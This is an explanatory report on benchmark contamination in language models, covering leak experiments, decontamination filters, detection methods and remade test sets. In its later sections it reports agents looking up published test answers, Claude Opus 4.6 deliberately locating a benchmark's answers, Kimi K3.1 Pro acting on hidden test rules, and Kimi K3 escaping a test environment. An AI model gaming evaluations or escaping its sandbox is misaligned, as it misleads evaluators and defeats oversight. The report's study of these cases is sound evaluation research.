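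Singh then trained two small add-ons, called adapters, for each model and type of task. Each adapter was trained on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so every task could be tested with one adapter that had been trained on its answer and one that had not. Singh repeated each training record 32 times. Accuracy without training on the answers was close to 25% in all four comparisons. Training on the answers added between 3.2 percentage points (Mistral 7B on database queries) and 10.7 points (Gemma 4 31B on the same queries). The gains hardly changed when Singh reworded the tasks, and were still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also renamed the parts of the program.

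This is strong evidence that memorised answers alone can raise a score, and that changing the surface of a question does not always remove the benefit. The size of the effect is less informative, because Singh used the adapters at a scale of 0.28 to 0.44 and in one case raised the temperature to 1.8, both of which probably weakened recall.

### The same problem in other words

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Ari Spiesberger and colleagues examined how often training data contains semantic duplicates, and what they do to scores. They count a training problem as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its post-training data:

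1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each test item, find the training texts with the most similar embeddings.
3. Ask a language model whether the best matches are semantic duplicates.
4. Ask a stronger language model to check the pairs that the first one accepted.

Every item in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems.

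One MBPP item asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. The search found a training text with a function that does exactly this, but with a different description and method. Simple exercises like this appear in any large collection of code, and it is debatable whether training on them amounts to training on the test. The figure for CodeForces is more striking, because its problems are longer and more distinctive, but it is also less certain. The first language model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had rejected. With hundreds of candidates per item, some matches could be false alarms that the second check also missed. The first model also missed many real duplicates, which is why Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds.

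Standard decontamination would have removed very few of these duplicates. The researchers tested this by rebuilding the filters that developers have described for several models and running them on the confirmed pairs.

| Filter | Removed from CodeForces pairs | Removed from MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (50 matching characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's (13 matching words in a row) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
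| Olmo 3's | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These filters look for shared strings of text, and two descriptions of the same problem may share none. The comparison puts these filters at a slight disadvantage, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data and may have removed the duplicates that a string filter catches easily. But models are trained on the duplicates that remain after filtering.

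Filtering had also missed some exact copies. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark on which the developers had reported a score. They have since corrected the error.

Some developers now check whether training data matches test questions in meaning as well as in wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a search across 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items, which make a manageable 5 million or so possible pairs. Pretraining text contains far more documents, and the search of Olmo 3's pretraining text covered only 1% of it.

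### Gains that reach unseen questions

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They also gave it a related test to see whether it had learnt something more general. In the table, "seen" means the half whose duplicates were in the training data.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact duplicates (seen / unseen) | Semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) | Related test, before and after semantic duplicates |
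|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

Training on exact duplicates of MBPP items produced classic memorisation. Accuracy rose by 17 points on the seen half and hardly at all on the unseen half. On MuSR, the model improved equally on both halves, so it must have learnt something about the puzzles in general, but it did no better on the related test. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalisation. It did not appear on every benchmark. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and the gains on MBPP carried over to HumanEval, the related test.

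The evidence that the MuSR gains are shallow is weak. The related test is TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% before fine-tuning and random guessing scores about 24%. A model that close to the floor could get better at detective puzzles without its score rising. The related test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. HumanEval is the best matched of the three related tests and the only one that largely avoids these problems, and it is the one on which Olmo 3 improved. The training examples also contained worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so Olmo 3 may have gained partly by imitating that reasoning.

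A second experiment used a more realistic dose. In the search, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP item were semantic duplicates, which comes to 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers prepared 10,000 clean examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of 125 MuSR items, four for each. After ten passes through this data, the unseen MuSR items showed these gains over a model trained on clean examples only:

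- Olmo 3 7B gained 11.4 points.
- Qwen3 8B gained 9.9 points.
- Qwen3.5 9B gained 11.4 points.

All three gains were statistically significant, but Olmo 3 showed no gain on the unseen items halfway through training. Its later gain arose partly because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The dose is also less natural than it sounds. It comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are common on the web, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR. Over ten passes, the model trained on each item's duplicates 40 times in total. The experiment shows what would happen if a benchmark like MuSR leaked as much as MBPP has, but it does not imply that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

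### When practice looks like a leak

A model that improves on unseen MuSR puzzles has practised that type of puzzle rather than memorised the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would call this training on the test task. They fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them, so that differences in earlier practice don't distort the comparison.

If semantic duplicates help mainly by making a puzzle type familiar, this remedy should remove most of their effect on a comparison. It would not remove the effect of memorised answers, which only some of the models would have. The MBPP results suggest that real leaks can involve both familiarity and memorisation, since exact duplicates helped mostly with the seen items, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves.

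Experimenters can separate the effect of leaked test questions from the effect of extra training by including models fine-tuned without the leak. Xiao and Cheng calibrated their method on 74 fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B, some trained on the test questions or paraphrases of them and others only on the official training questions. The clean models in the MuSR experiment served a similar purpose. General fine-tuning with no MuSR duplicates raised the two Qwen models' accuracy on unseen puzzles by about 8 points, nearly as much as the duplicates then added.

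### Why the results differ

Putting four copies of a question into the training data raised scores by more than 15 points in one experiment, but ten copies of a whole test barely raised them in another. The table shows how the conditions differed. Some of the shares of training data are approximations calculated from the sizes given in each paper.

| Experiment | Stage | Copies | Share of training data | Answer format | Rise in accuracy |
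|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues, 774 million parameters | Pretraining | 4 exact | 0.01% | Choice of options | 16 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 344 million parameters | Pretraining | 10 exact | 0.2% | Written solution | Close to 0 |
| *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 3 exact | 27% | Mostly written solutions | 11 points |
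| Spiesberger and colleagues, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 4 reworded, ten passes | 5% | Choice of suspects, after reasoning | 13–17 points seen, 10–11 unseen |

The answer format probably explains most of the contrast between the first two rows. The planted MATH problems took up a larger share of the training text and lowered the model's loss, but the model had to reproduce an entire solution before its score could change. The same leak can therefore seriously distort scores on a multiple-choice test without affecting scores on a test that requires written solutions, at least in models that cannot solve the problems themselves.

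Much of the disagreement about whether leaks matter comes from when they occur in training. Bordt and colleagues found that training on clean text gradually erases a leak's effect, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that longer training weakens it. Developers now often train on far more text than is compute-optimal. OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times as much as the Chinchilla rule suggests, so a few copies of test questions early in its pretraining were probably harmless. Much less clean text follows a leak in midtraining or post-training. This supports the decision of Olmo 3's developers to concentrate their filtering on midtraining, although the ZebraLogic puzzles still entered the training data at a later stage.

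The realistic number of copies depends on the benchmark. Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of educational web text for their own test questions. Most had no significant overlap with the text. The rest, mainly from BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Easy, usually appeared fewer than ten times, and the matching text sometimes contained only the passage a question was about, without the answer. Inserting hundreds of copies is therefore useful for studying how memorisation works, but it is a poor model of an accidental leak.

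The type of duplicate determines which test items a model improves on. A model trained on exact copies can memorize the answers to those particular items, and the MATH results show how completely such gains can disappear when the wording changes. Training on reworded copies also improves scores on similar items, including some that never leaked. An evaluator who compares leaked with unleaked items from the same benchmark would miss this broader effect, because scores rise in both groups.

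### What small models cannot show

The largest model in any of these experiments had 31 billion parameters, and the pretraining experiments stopped at 7 billion. The leading companies' models are much larger, and the known effects of scale work in opposite directions. Larger models memorise more from the same number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kocyigit and colleagues in which leaked translations inflated the scores of a model with 8 billion parameters more than those of one with 1 billion. But larger models are also trained on more text, so they have more opportunity to forget leaked questions. In the compute-optimal runs by Bordt and colleagues, where the amount of training text grew with model size, the effect of a leak showed no clear trend.

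Small models are least informative about semantic duplicates. Bordt and colleagues left reworded questions out of their study because their models were too weak to make much use of them, so the results would have understated the effect on realistic models. A stronger model may gain from training texts that a small model cannot connect with the test, because it can recognise a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that developers also rephrase text to produce more training data. This may create semantic duplicates faster than they appear on the web.

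A strong model has less to gain from any leak, though, as the earlier formula implies. The small models trained on MATH had almost no mathematical ability, so the experiment could not show how recall and reasoning combine. A strong model might start from a half-remembered answer and work out the rest, or it might ignore what it remembers and solve the problem from scratch.

None of these experiments planted test items in a long run of reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how developers train reasoning models. The closest evidence comes from an accidental leak in Olmo 3's training data. The model's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the stage whose data contained the test puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the increase, but the same stage also trained the model to reason better, and nobody has published a run without the leaked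 puzzles for comparison.

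## Looking for leaked questions in training data, models and transcripts

Unlike the researchers who planted test questions, an evaluator with a finished model doesn't know whether the questions were in its training data and has to look for traces of them. The method depends mostly on what the evaluator can access. Developers can search their own training data. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate the probability it assigns to any text, but customers of a closed model usually see only its replies. For agents, there may also be a transcript of what the model wrote, which commands it ran and which pages it opened.

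### Matching text in the training data

The oldest method is the string matching that developers use for decontamination. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the benchmarks and the training data. It acknowledged in its 2020 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, that a bug had left some of the matching text in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI instead compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score on the items that had no match, and found little difference on most benchmarks.

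The check raised many false alarms. It flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading tests, QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. In every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions or answers.

String matching misses short items as well as the reworded ones that Spiesberger and colleagues studied. The OpenBookQA item about what predators eat has six words, including its four options, so it cannot contain a run of 13 words. A filter that matches shorter runs would catch it but would also flag more unrelated text.

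Outsiders can repeat such a search only if the developer publishes the training data, as the developers of Olmo 3 did. Other developers publish much less. A Chinese news report on Baidu's November 2026 release of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, IT之家's *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, lists steps to filter web pages for quality and remove duplicate code, but mentions no search for benchmark items.

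### Asking a model to recite

A canary string is a unique code that a benchmark's creators place in its files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and outsiders can check for a leak by giving a model the start of the code and seeing whether it completes the rest. A code of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so if a model reproduces the code, it was almost certainly in the training data. But it may have come from a paper or forum post that quotes the code without any of the test items.

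Canary strings also miss many leaks, because people who copy questions to another website often don't copy the string. BIG-Bench has a canary string, but parts of the benchmark still entered GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI left it out of the GPT-4 results it published in 2023.

A second approach is to give the model the first half of an item and ask for the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu (2024), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, did this with and without naming the benchmark. If naming it brings the model's continuation much closer to the original, the model has probably seen the item. The method needs only the model's replies, but predictable wording can cause false alarms. A model could finish a problem that begins "Anna has three apples and buys two more" without having seen it, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* objects to prompting with half an item for this reason.

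Evaluators can estimate the rate of false alarms by including made-up items. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes such a test. Anthropic built a benchmark from 21 software bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026, that models had to find in the unpatched source code. To check whether the models had already seen the bugs, the researchers asked each model about them without showing it the code, and also asked about bugs they had invented.

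Claude Sonnet 5 recalled three of the real bugs, but it claimed to remember made-up ones about as often, so those three are weak evidence that its training data included them. Claude Opus 5 and later models each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024 and at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. This drop is good evidence that their training data included text about the older bugs.

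Failure to recall is weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled none of the 21 bugs, although the ten older ones had been public for most of a year or longer when Anthropic released it. Those bugs may have been in its training data without the model retaining enough to describe them.

Recall tests can also help correct a comparison between models. According to Help Net Security, Opus 4.5 rediscovered 5 of the 21 bugs from the code alone, and Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 15. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, Opus 4.5 rediscovered 1 and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 5. The improvement therefore does not seem to come only from memory, but nine bugs are too few to be sure. Even if Mythos 5.2 found the same bug as Opus 4.5 and four more, two equally good models would produce a result this lopsided one time in eight.

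### A preference for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) presents a way to control the rate of false alarms statistically. Benchmark files list their items in a fixed, often arbitrary order. A model that has memorised the file may assign that order a higher probability than other orders, which a model that has never seen the file would not be expected to do.

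1. Join all the items into one text in their published order, and calculate the probability that the model gives it.
2. Shuffle the items and calculate the probability again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often a shuffled version is at least as probable as the published one.

Suppose the published order scores higher than each of 99 shuffles. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would be equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it would come first only 1% of the time. That 1% applies to each test separately, so an evaluator who checks 20 benchmarks on five clean models at this threshold should expect one false alarm.

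The guarantee fails if the order is not arbitrary, because items sorted by subject or difficulty are more predictable than shuffled ones, even for a model that was not trained on them. The test also misses leaks that did not preserve the order, such as questions scattered across many web pages, and it has little power when the training data contained only a few copies. It needs the probabilities the model assigns to the input text, which companies that sell access to closed models often do not provide.

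### Guessing membership from probabilities

Membership inference is a way of estimating whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text, on the assumption that loss is lower for familiar text, but easy text also has low loss whether or not the model has seen it. Two common refinements are meant to correct for this. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, and the Zlib ratio compares the loss with how much ordinary compression software can shrink the text.

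Membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, have a poor record on language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues found that they barely beat guessing in most settings when the seen and unseen texts were of the same kind. Large models see most texts only once or a few times, so each text has only a slight effect on the model. Some earlier attacks succeeded because the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones, so a method could score well by recognising recent topics.

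A moderately accurate detection method can still mislead evaluators when few items have leaked. Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items were in the training data, and that a method flags 60% of the leaked items and 20% of the others. It will flag 30 leaked items and 190 clean ones, so only about one in seven flagged items will have leaked.

### Whether examples help

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by judging a whole dataset at once. Its method, CoDeC, relies on the fact that a few examples in the prompt normally help a model predict similar text. If the model has already learned the dataset, the examples add little new information and may interfere with its recall.

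1. Take one item from the dataset and measure the average log probability that the model gives to its tokens.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it, and measure the first item again.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second. A negative result means that the added example made the prediction worse.
4. Repeat for every item. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items with a negative result.

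If the added example worsens the prediction on 95 of 100 items, the score is 95%. The researchers found that 100 items are enough for a stable score. The method requires access to token probabilities but not to the training data, and the model does not have to generate any text.

The researchers tested CoDeC on 13 open models whose training data they knew. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a dataset the model was trained on gets a higher score than one it was not. Guessing would give 50%.

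| Method | AUC across all models |
|---|---|
| Loss | 75.7% |
| Min-K% | 78.5% |
| Zlib ratio | 89.6% |
| CoDeC | 99.9% |

This comparison is probably too easy. The seen data included sections of the Pile, a large text collection, while the unseen data consisted of benchmarks, news and websites published after the models' training data ended. The two groups therefore differ in age and type as well as in whether the models were trained on them. Large sections of a training collection should also be easier to detect than a few copies of a 500-item benchmark.

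A second experiment removes the first of these concerns, because it compares scores for the same dataset before and after a model is trained on it. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Qwen3, whose original training data is secret, on one dataset at a time. The score for that dataset always rose above 90%. Fine-tuning exposes a model to a dataset much more heavily than a small leak in pretraining would, so this result does not show that CoDeC can find such a leak.

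A high CoDeC score also does not show which items a model was trained on. After a model was fine-tuned on some MMLU questions, its scores were high on MMLU questions outside its training data and slightly raised on other question-and-answer benchmarks. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that training on synthetic data of the same kind can have this effect. A high score could therefore come from training on leaked items or on similar ones.

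Most datasets had their own typical score, somewhere between 0% and 60%, that changed little between models. The researchers warn that even a score near 50% is not a sign of contamination for a very varied dataset, especially if other models get similar scores. A score far above those of other models on the same dataset is a better reason to suspect contamination.

Later training can hide the signals that detection methods rely on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that even brief reinforcement learning hid most of the evidence that a model had earlier trained on test items. Most methods also performed close to chance when the last stage of a strong reasoning model's training included leaked questions with worked reasoning. A developer who cheated would therefore have a good chance of escaping detection.

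### Base models that write out the test

Base models have not gone through these later stages. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, looks for leaks by letting them continue generating text after an answer. It applied this procedure to four base models and 20 benchmarks. The ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base output with the misspelling "examble" comes from this study.

1. Give the model several solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary few-shot test.
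2. Switch off the signals that normally end the output after the answer, so that the model writes on until it reaches a length limit.
3. Compare everything it writes after its answer with the rest of the benchmark's test items, leaving out any that were in the prompt.
4. Count an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, together in one place.

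The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing but does not accept paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program does not count. GSM8K is an exception, since only the final number in its worked solution has to match.

When a model recites a test item that was not even partly in the prompt, this is much stronger evidence than the completion of a half-given item. Coincidence cannot plausibly explain a long problem description followed by its official solution. In one OpenBookQA output, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question about saving money for a holiday and then continued through the test file in its published order, and 14 of its next 15 items matched completely. Each test item is used as the question in turn, so a model that keeps reciting the items that follow will eventually write out most of the file.

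The table gives the share of items that each model reproduced with the answer.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 14.4% | 13.8% | 12.6% | 12.7% |
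| MBPP | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four models reproduced some of HumanEval, which has been on the web since 2021. MiMo-V2.5-Base wrote out most of it, including the problem with the misspelling, but very little of the other benchmarks. Ordinary copies in code repositories could explain that pattern. ERNIE's results are harder to explain this way because they include GPQA, which its creators distribute in a password-protected file to keep it away from web crawlers. Someone who opened the file may have posted the questions elsewhere. The outputs do not show whether the items entered the training data by accident or on purpose.

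The leak must have happened during pretraining. According to IT之家, Baidu released the weights from the end of pretraining on 33.5 trillion tokens, before any midtraining or post-training. Bordt and colleagues found that the benefit of seeing a few copies of a test item early in training gradually fades, so word-for-word recall after such a long run suggests that the items appeared in ERNIE's training data many times or late in the run. Filtering only the midtraining data would not have prevented the leak.

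### Marking the leaked items wrong

The researchers then asked how much the leaked items had contributed to each model's score. They ran the benchmarks normally, but marked every reproduced item wrong and kept it in the total. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. The last column below applies the same rule to every item whose question the model reproduced, whether or not it also reproduced the options and answer.

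| Model | Usual average on 20 benchmarks | Adjusted, full match | Adjusted, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 | 60.9 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 | 71.1 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 | 74.5 |

On the adjusted score, ERNIE falls from first place to last against the same three rivals Baidu compared it with at its release, so the leak is directly relevant to the company's claims. But the adjusted score assumes that a model would have failed every item it can recite. It is therefore a lower bound, and can be far below the accuracy the model would have had without the leak.

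ERNIE reproduced 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems and solved all six of the others. Its adjusted score is 3.7% because it counts those six out of all 164 problems. Its accuracy on the problems it did not reproduce, calculated here from the published scores, is 100%. The two measures also differ on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | ERNIE's usual score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on items it did not reproduce | Usual scores of the other three models |
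|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 items) | 76–99% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% (73 items) | 88–96% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% (about 260 items) | 72–85% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% (293 items) | 48–51% |

ERNIE leads its rivals by more than eight points on GPQA, but it scores about the same as they do on the items it did not reproduce. This suggests that the leak produced the lead and that ERNIE is otherwise typical of its class on this test. The comparison is rough, because the items ERNIE did not reproduce may be easier or harder than the others, and it may have memorised some of them too.

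Being able to recite an item also did not guarantee a correct answer. ERNIE correctly answered about 76% of the GPQA items it could reproduce in the normal test, although it had written out the correct answer to each of them in another run. A model can evidently store an item without always using it, as Magar and Schwartz had shown for much smaller models.

The lower bound holds only if the matching caught every leak, but it missed many on HumanEval+. This benchmark has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the descriptions of 98.8% of the problems, but reproduced both the description and the HumanEval+ solution for only 6.1%, so the strict rule marked few of them wrong. Its adjusted score is 78.7% on HumanEval+ and 3.7% on HumanEval. ERNIE's overall average of 68.6 therefore still includes a good deal of credit for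 leaked problems.

### Missing matches and weak matches

A benchmark with no matches may still have leaked. The procedure finds only items that a model writes out spontaneously, in full and in the benchmark's format. It will miss items that appeared in the training data in reworded form, and items that the model has memorized well enough to answer but not to recite. For example, none of the four models reproduced a MATH-500 problem with its answer, but ERNIE reproduced the text of 2% of the problems.

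ERNIE's 6.9% for MMLU and 34.6% for GPQA are not comparable, because the models could write up to 4,096 tokens after a GPQA question but only 256 after an MMLU question. In one published example, 256 tokens left room for about three more questions. The true figure for MMLU may therefore be much higher.

Matches on WinoGrande are weak evidence of a leak, because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. One sentence reads "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so _ always got the easier cases", where the blank stands for Maria. In its twin, "harder" replaces "easier" and the answer is Sarah. A model that has just seen one sentence can easily write the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including the two that reproduced little else, which would be expected if the pairs explain the matches.

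### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Finished assistants rarely continue text this way, but their reasoning during a task can reveal what they were trained on. The clearest recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In its launch post, Moonshot describes the model as its most capable open-weight model and claims major advances in coding.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to do through a computer's command line. The agent sees the instructions but not the tests that check its work. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker examined K3.1 Pro's attempts in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a technical report for R40 Research dated 3 November 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. They found that the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict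 one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the main test on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. The paper also tried a more direct probe, which started the model's reasoning for it and had it list the instructions it had received. A language model then searched the output for hidden rules that the task had not given.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
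|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

The replication supports the original finding, with a lower rate for K3.1 Pro and a rate above zero for K3. If the two models were equally likely to state hidden rules, one of them would account for at least nine of the ten cases in normal solving only about 2% of the time. The researchers call the findings candidates because the language model that did the counting may have made mistakes.

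Some candidate leaks may have an innocent explanation. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and does not mention vocal ranges. K3.1 Pro listed ranges for all four voices, and they matched the hidden test exactly. Music textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, so a model trained on them might supply the ranges unprompted. Textbooks differ by a note or two, though, so an exact match on all four voices is somewhat suspicious.

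A task on radioactivity in food provides better evidence. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its calculation, wrote that its instructions forbade it, and left it out despite a concern about the physics. The instructions contain no such ban, and the researchers found no earlier tool output that could have supplied it. The model's answer fell within the range the hidden test accepts. General knowledge does not explain why a model would attribute a specific ban to instructions that lack it.

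These results do not show how the model learnt the rules. The text of the tests may have been in its training data. Or Moonshot may have used these tasks or close copies for reinforcement learning. The model could then have learnt the rules from the rewards its attempts earned, without training on the text of the tests. Either would inflate its Terminal-Bench score. Moonshot's launch post does not address the finding because it predates the R40 report.

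### Answers found during a test

The check for earlier tool outputs was necessary because an agent can also come across an answer while it works. Evaluators then have to look in the transcript, because the training data and the model's weights won't show it.

Han and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, examined agents that could search the web while answering benchmark questions. For a small share of the questions, the agents found copies of the benchmark, with answers, on a site that hosts datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions dropped. Transcripts alone could not have shown how much the copies raised accuracy, because an agent may open a page containing the answer to a question it could have answered anyway.

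Reviews of security tests have found similar behaviour. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported that agents looked up published solutions to security exercises they were supposed to solve themselves. Tom Chivers of the news site Semafor describes a more recent case, in which Kimi K3 escaped the confined environment of a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online.

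An agent may also search for the test deliberately. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. In most of the cases of leaked answers that Anthropic found, the model came across answers that other people had published. In a few, the model inferred that the question probably came from a benchmark, worked out which one and obtained the answer. Blocking known copies of a benchmark would prevent most accidental finds, but is less reliable against an agent that keeps looking for another copy.

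People reviewing transcripts can mistake a legitimate source for a leak. A test like BrowseComp requires the model to find a page that contains the answer, so reviewers have to distinguish such pages from those that reproduce the test item. They can also miss a leak if the developer releases only a summary of the model's reasoning, or if the answer appeared in a long file that nobody recognised as a solution. Long agent runs produce far more text than people can read, so evaluators increasingly use language models to search the transcripts, then check the flagged passages by hand.

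## Comparing scores on old and newly written questions

Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on a public test with its scores on newly written questions of the same kind. A model that has memorised the public test's answers should do worse on the new questions. The comparison uses only the model's answers, so it works on both open and closed models, even when evaluators can't see the training data or token probabilities.

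Evaluators can get unseen questions by writing new ones using the same method as the old ones, or by altering the old ones so that the published answers are no longer correct. They can also sort existing questions by whether they appeared before or after the model's cutoff, the date its training data ends. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, survey benchmarks that rely on dates or on regenerated questions, including LiveCodeBench and LiveBench. With any of these designs, a lower score on the new questions can mean that the model had memorised the old ones or that the new ones are harder.

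### The ImageNet remake

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that classifiers sort into a thousand categories. By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years. The classifiers were trained on separate images, so the worry was overuse of the test set rather than leaked answers.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. For ImageNet, they went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr, took photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

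The researchers split such a drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is how much better a model does on the old test images than on other images of the same kind. Tuning against the test increases this gap, and training on the test would too. The distribution gap comes from differences in the kind of image, such as harder photographs in the new set. Sampling error comes from which new images the researchers happened to draw. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, it is at most about one percentage point either way, far too little to explain the drop.

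To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared classifiers from different years. If tuning had inflated the old scores, later classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7. The classifiers' ranking hardly changed. The researchers also recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by using only their easiest candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overuse of the old test was an unlikely cause of the lower scores.

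The comparison of gains is weaker evidence than it seems, because the slope would be above 1 even if later classifiers had adapted slightly to the test. Under the formula from item response theory, harder images lower accuracy by fewer points for a classifier at 83% than for one at 57%. Comparing odds is fairer, because in that formula a given rise in difficulty cuts every model's odds of a correct answer by the same proportion. The published accuracies imply that the odds fell by 40% for AlexNet, an early neural network, and by 46% for the best classifier. Later classifiers may therefore have adapted a little, although the formula is only approximate for a test that mixes easy and hard images. Most of the drop still affected old and new classifiers alike, which fits the researchers' explanation.

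### A remake of a school arithmetic test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the same design to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their remake, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model:

1. A writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps, and wrote a new one that took the same number.
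2. Reviewers checked the problem, and another person solved it without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded it if the two answers differed.
3. The researchers dropped further problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models find big numbers harder.

They then checked whether the two sets were equally hard. Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of each group of five, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets.

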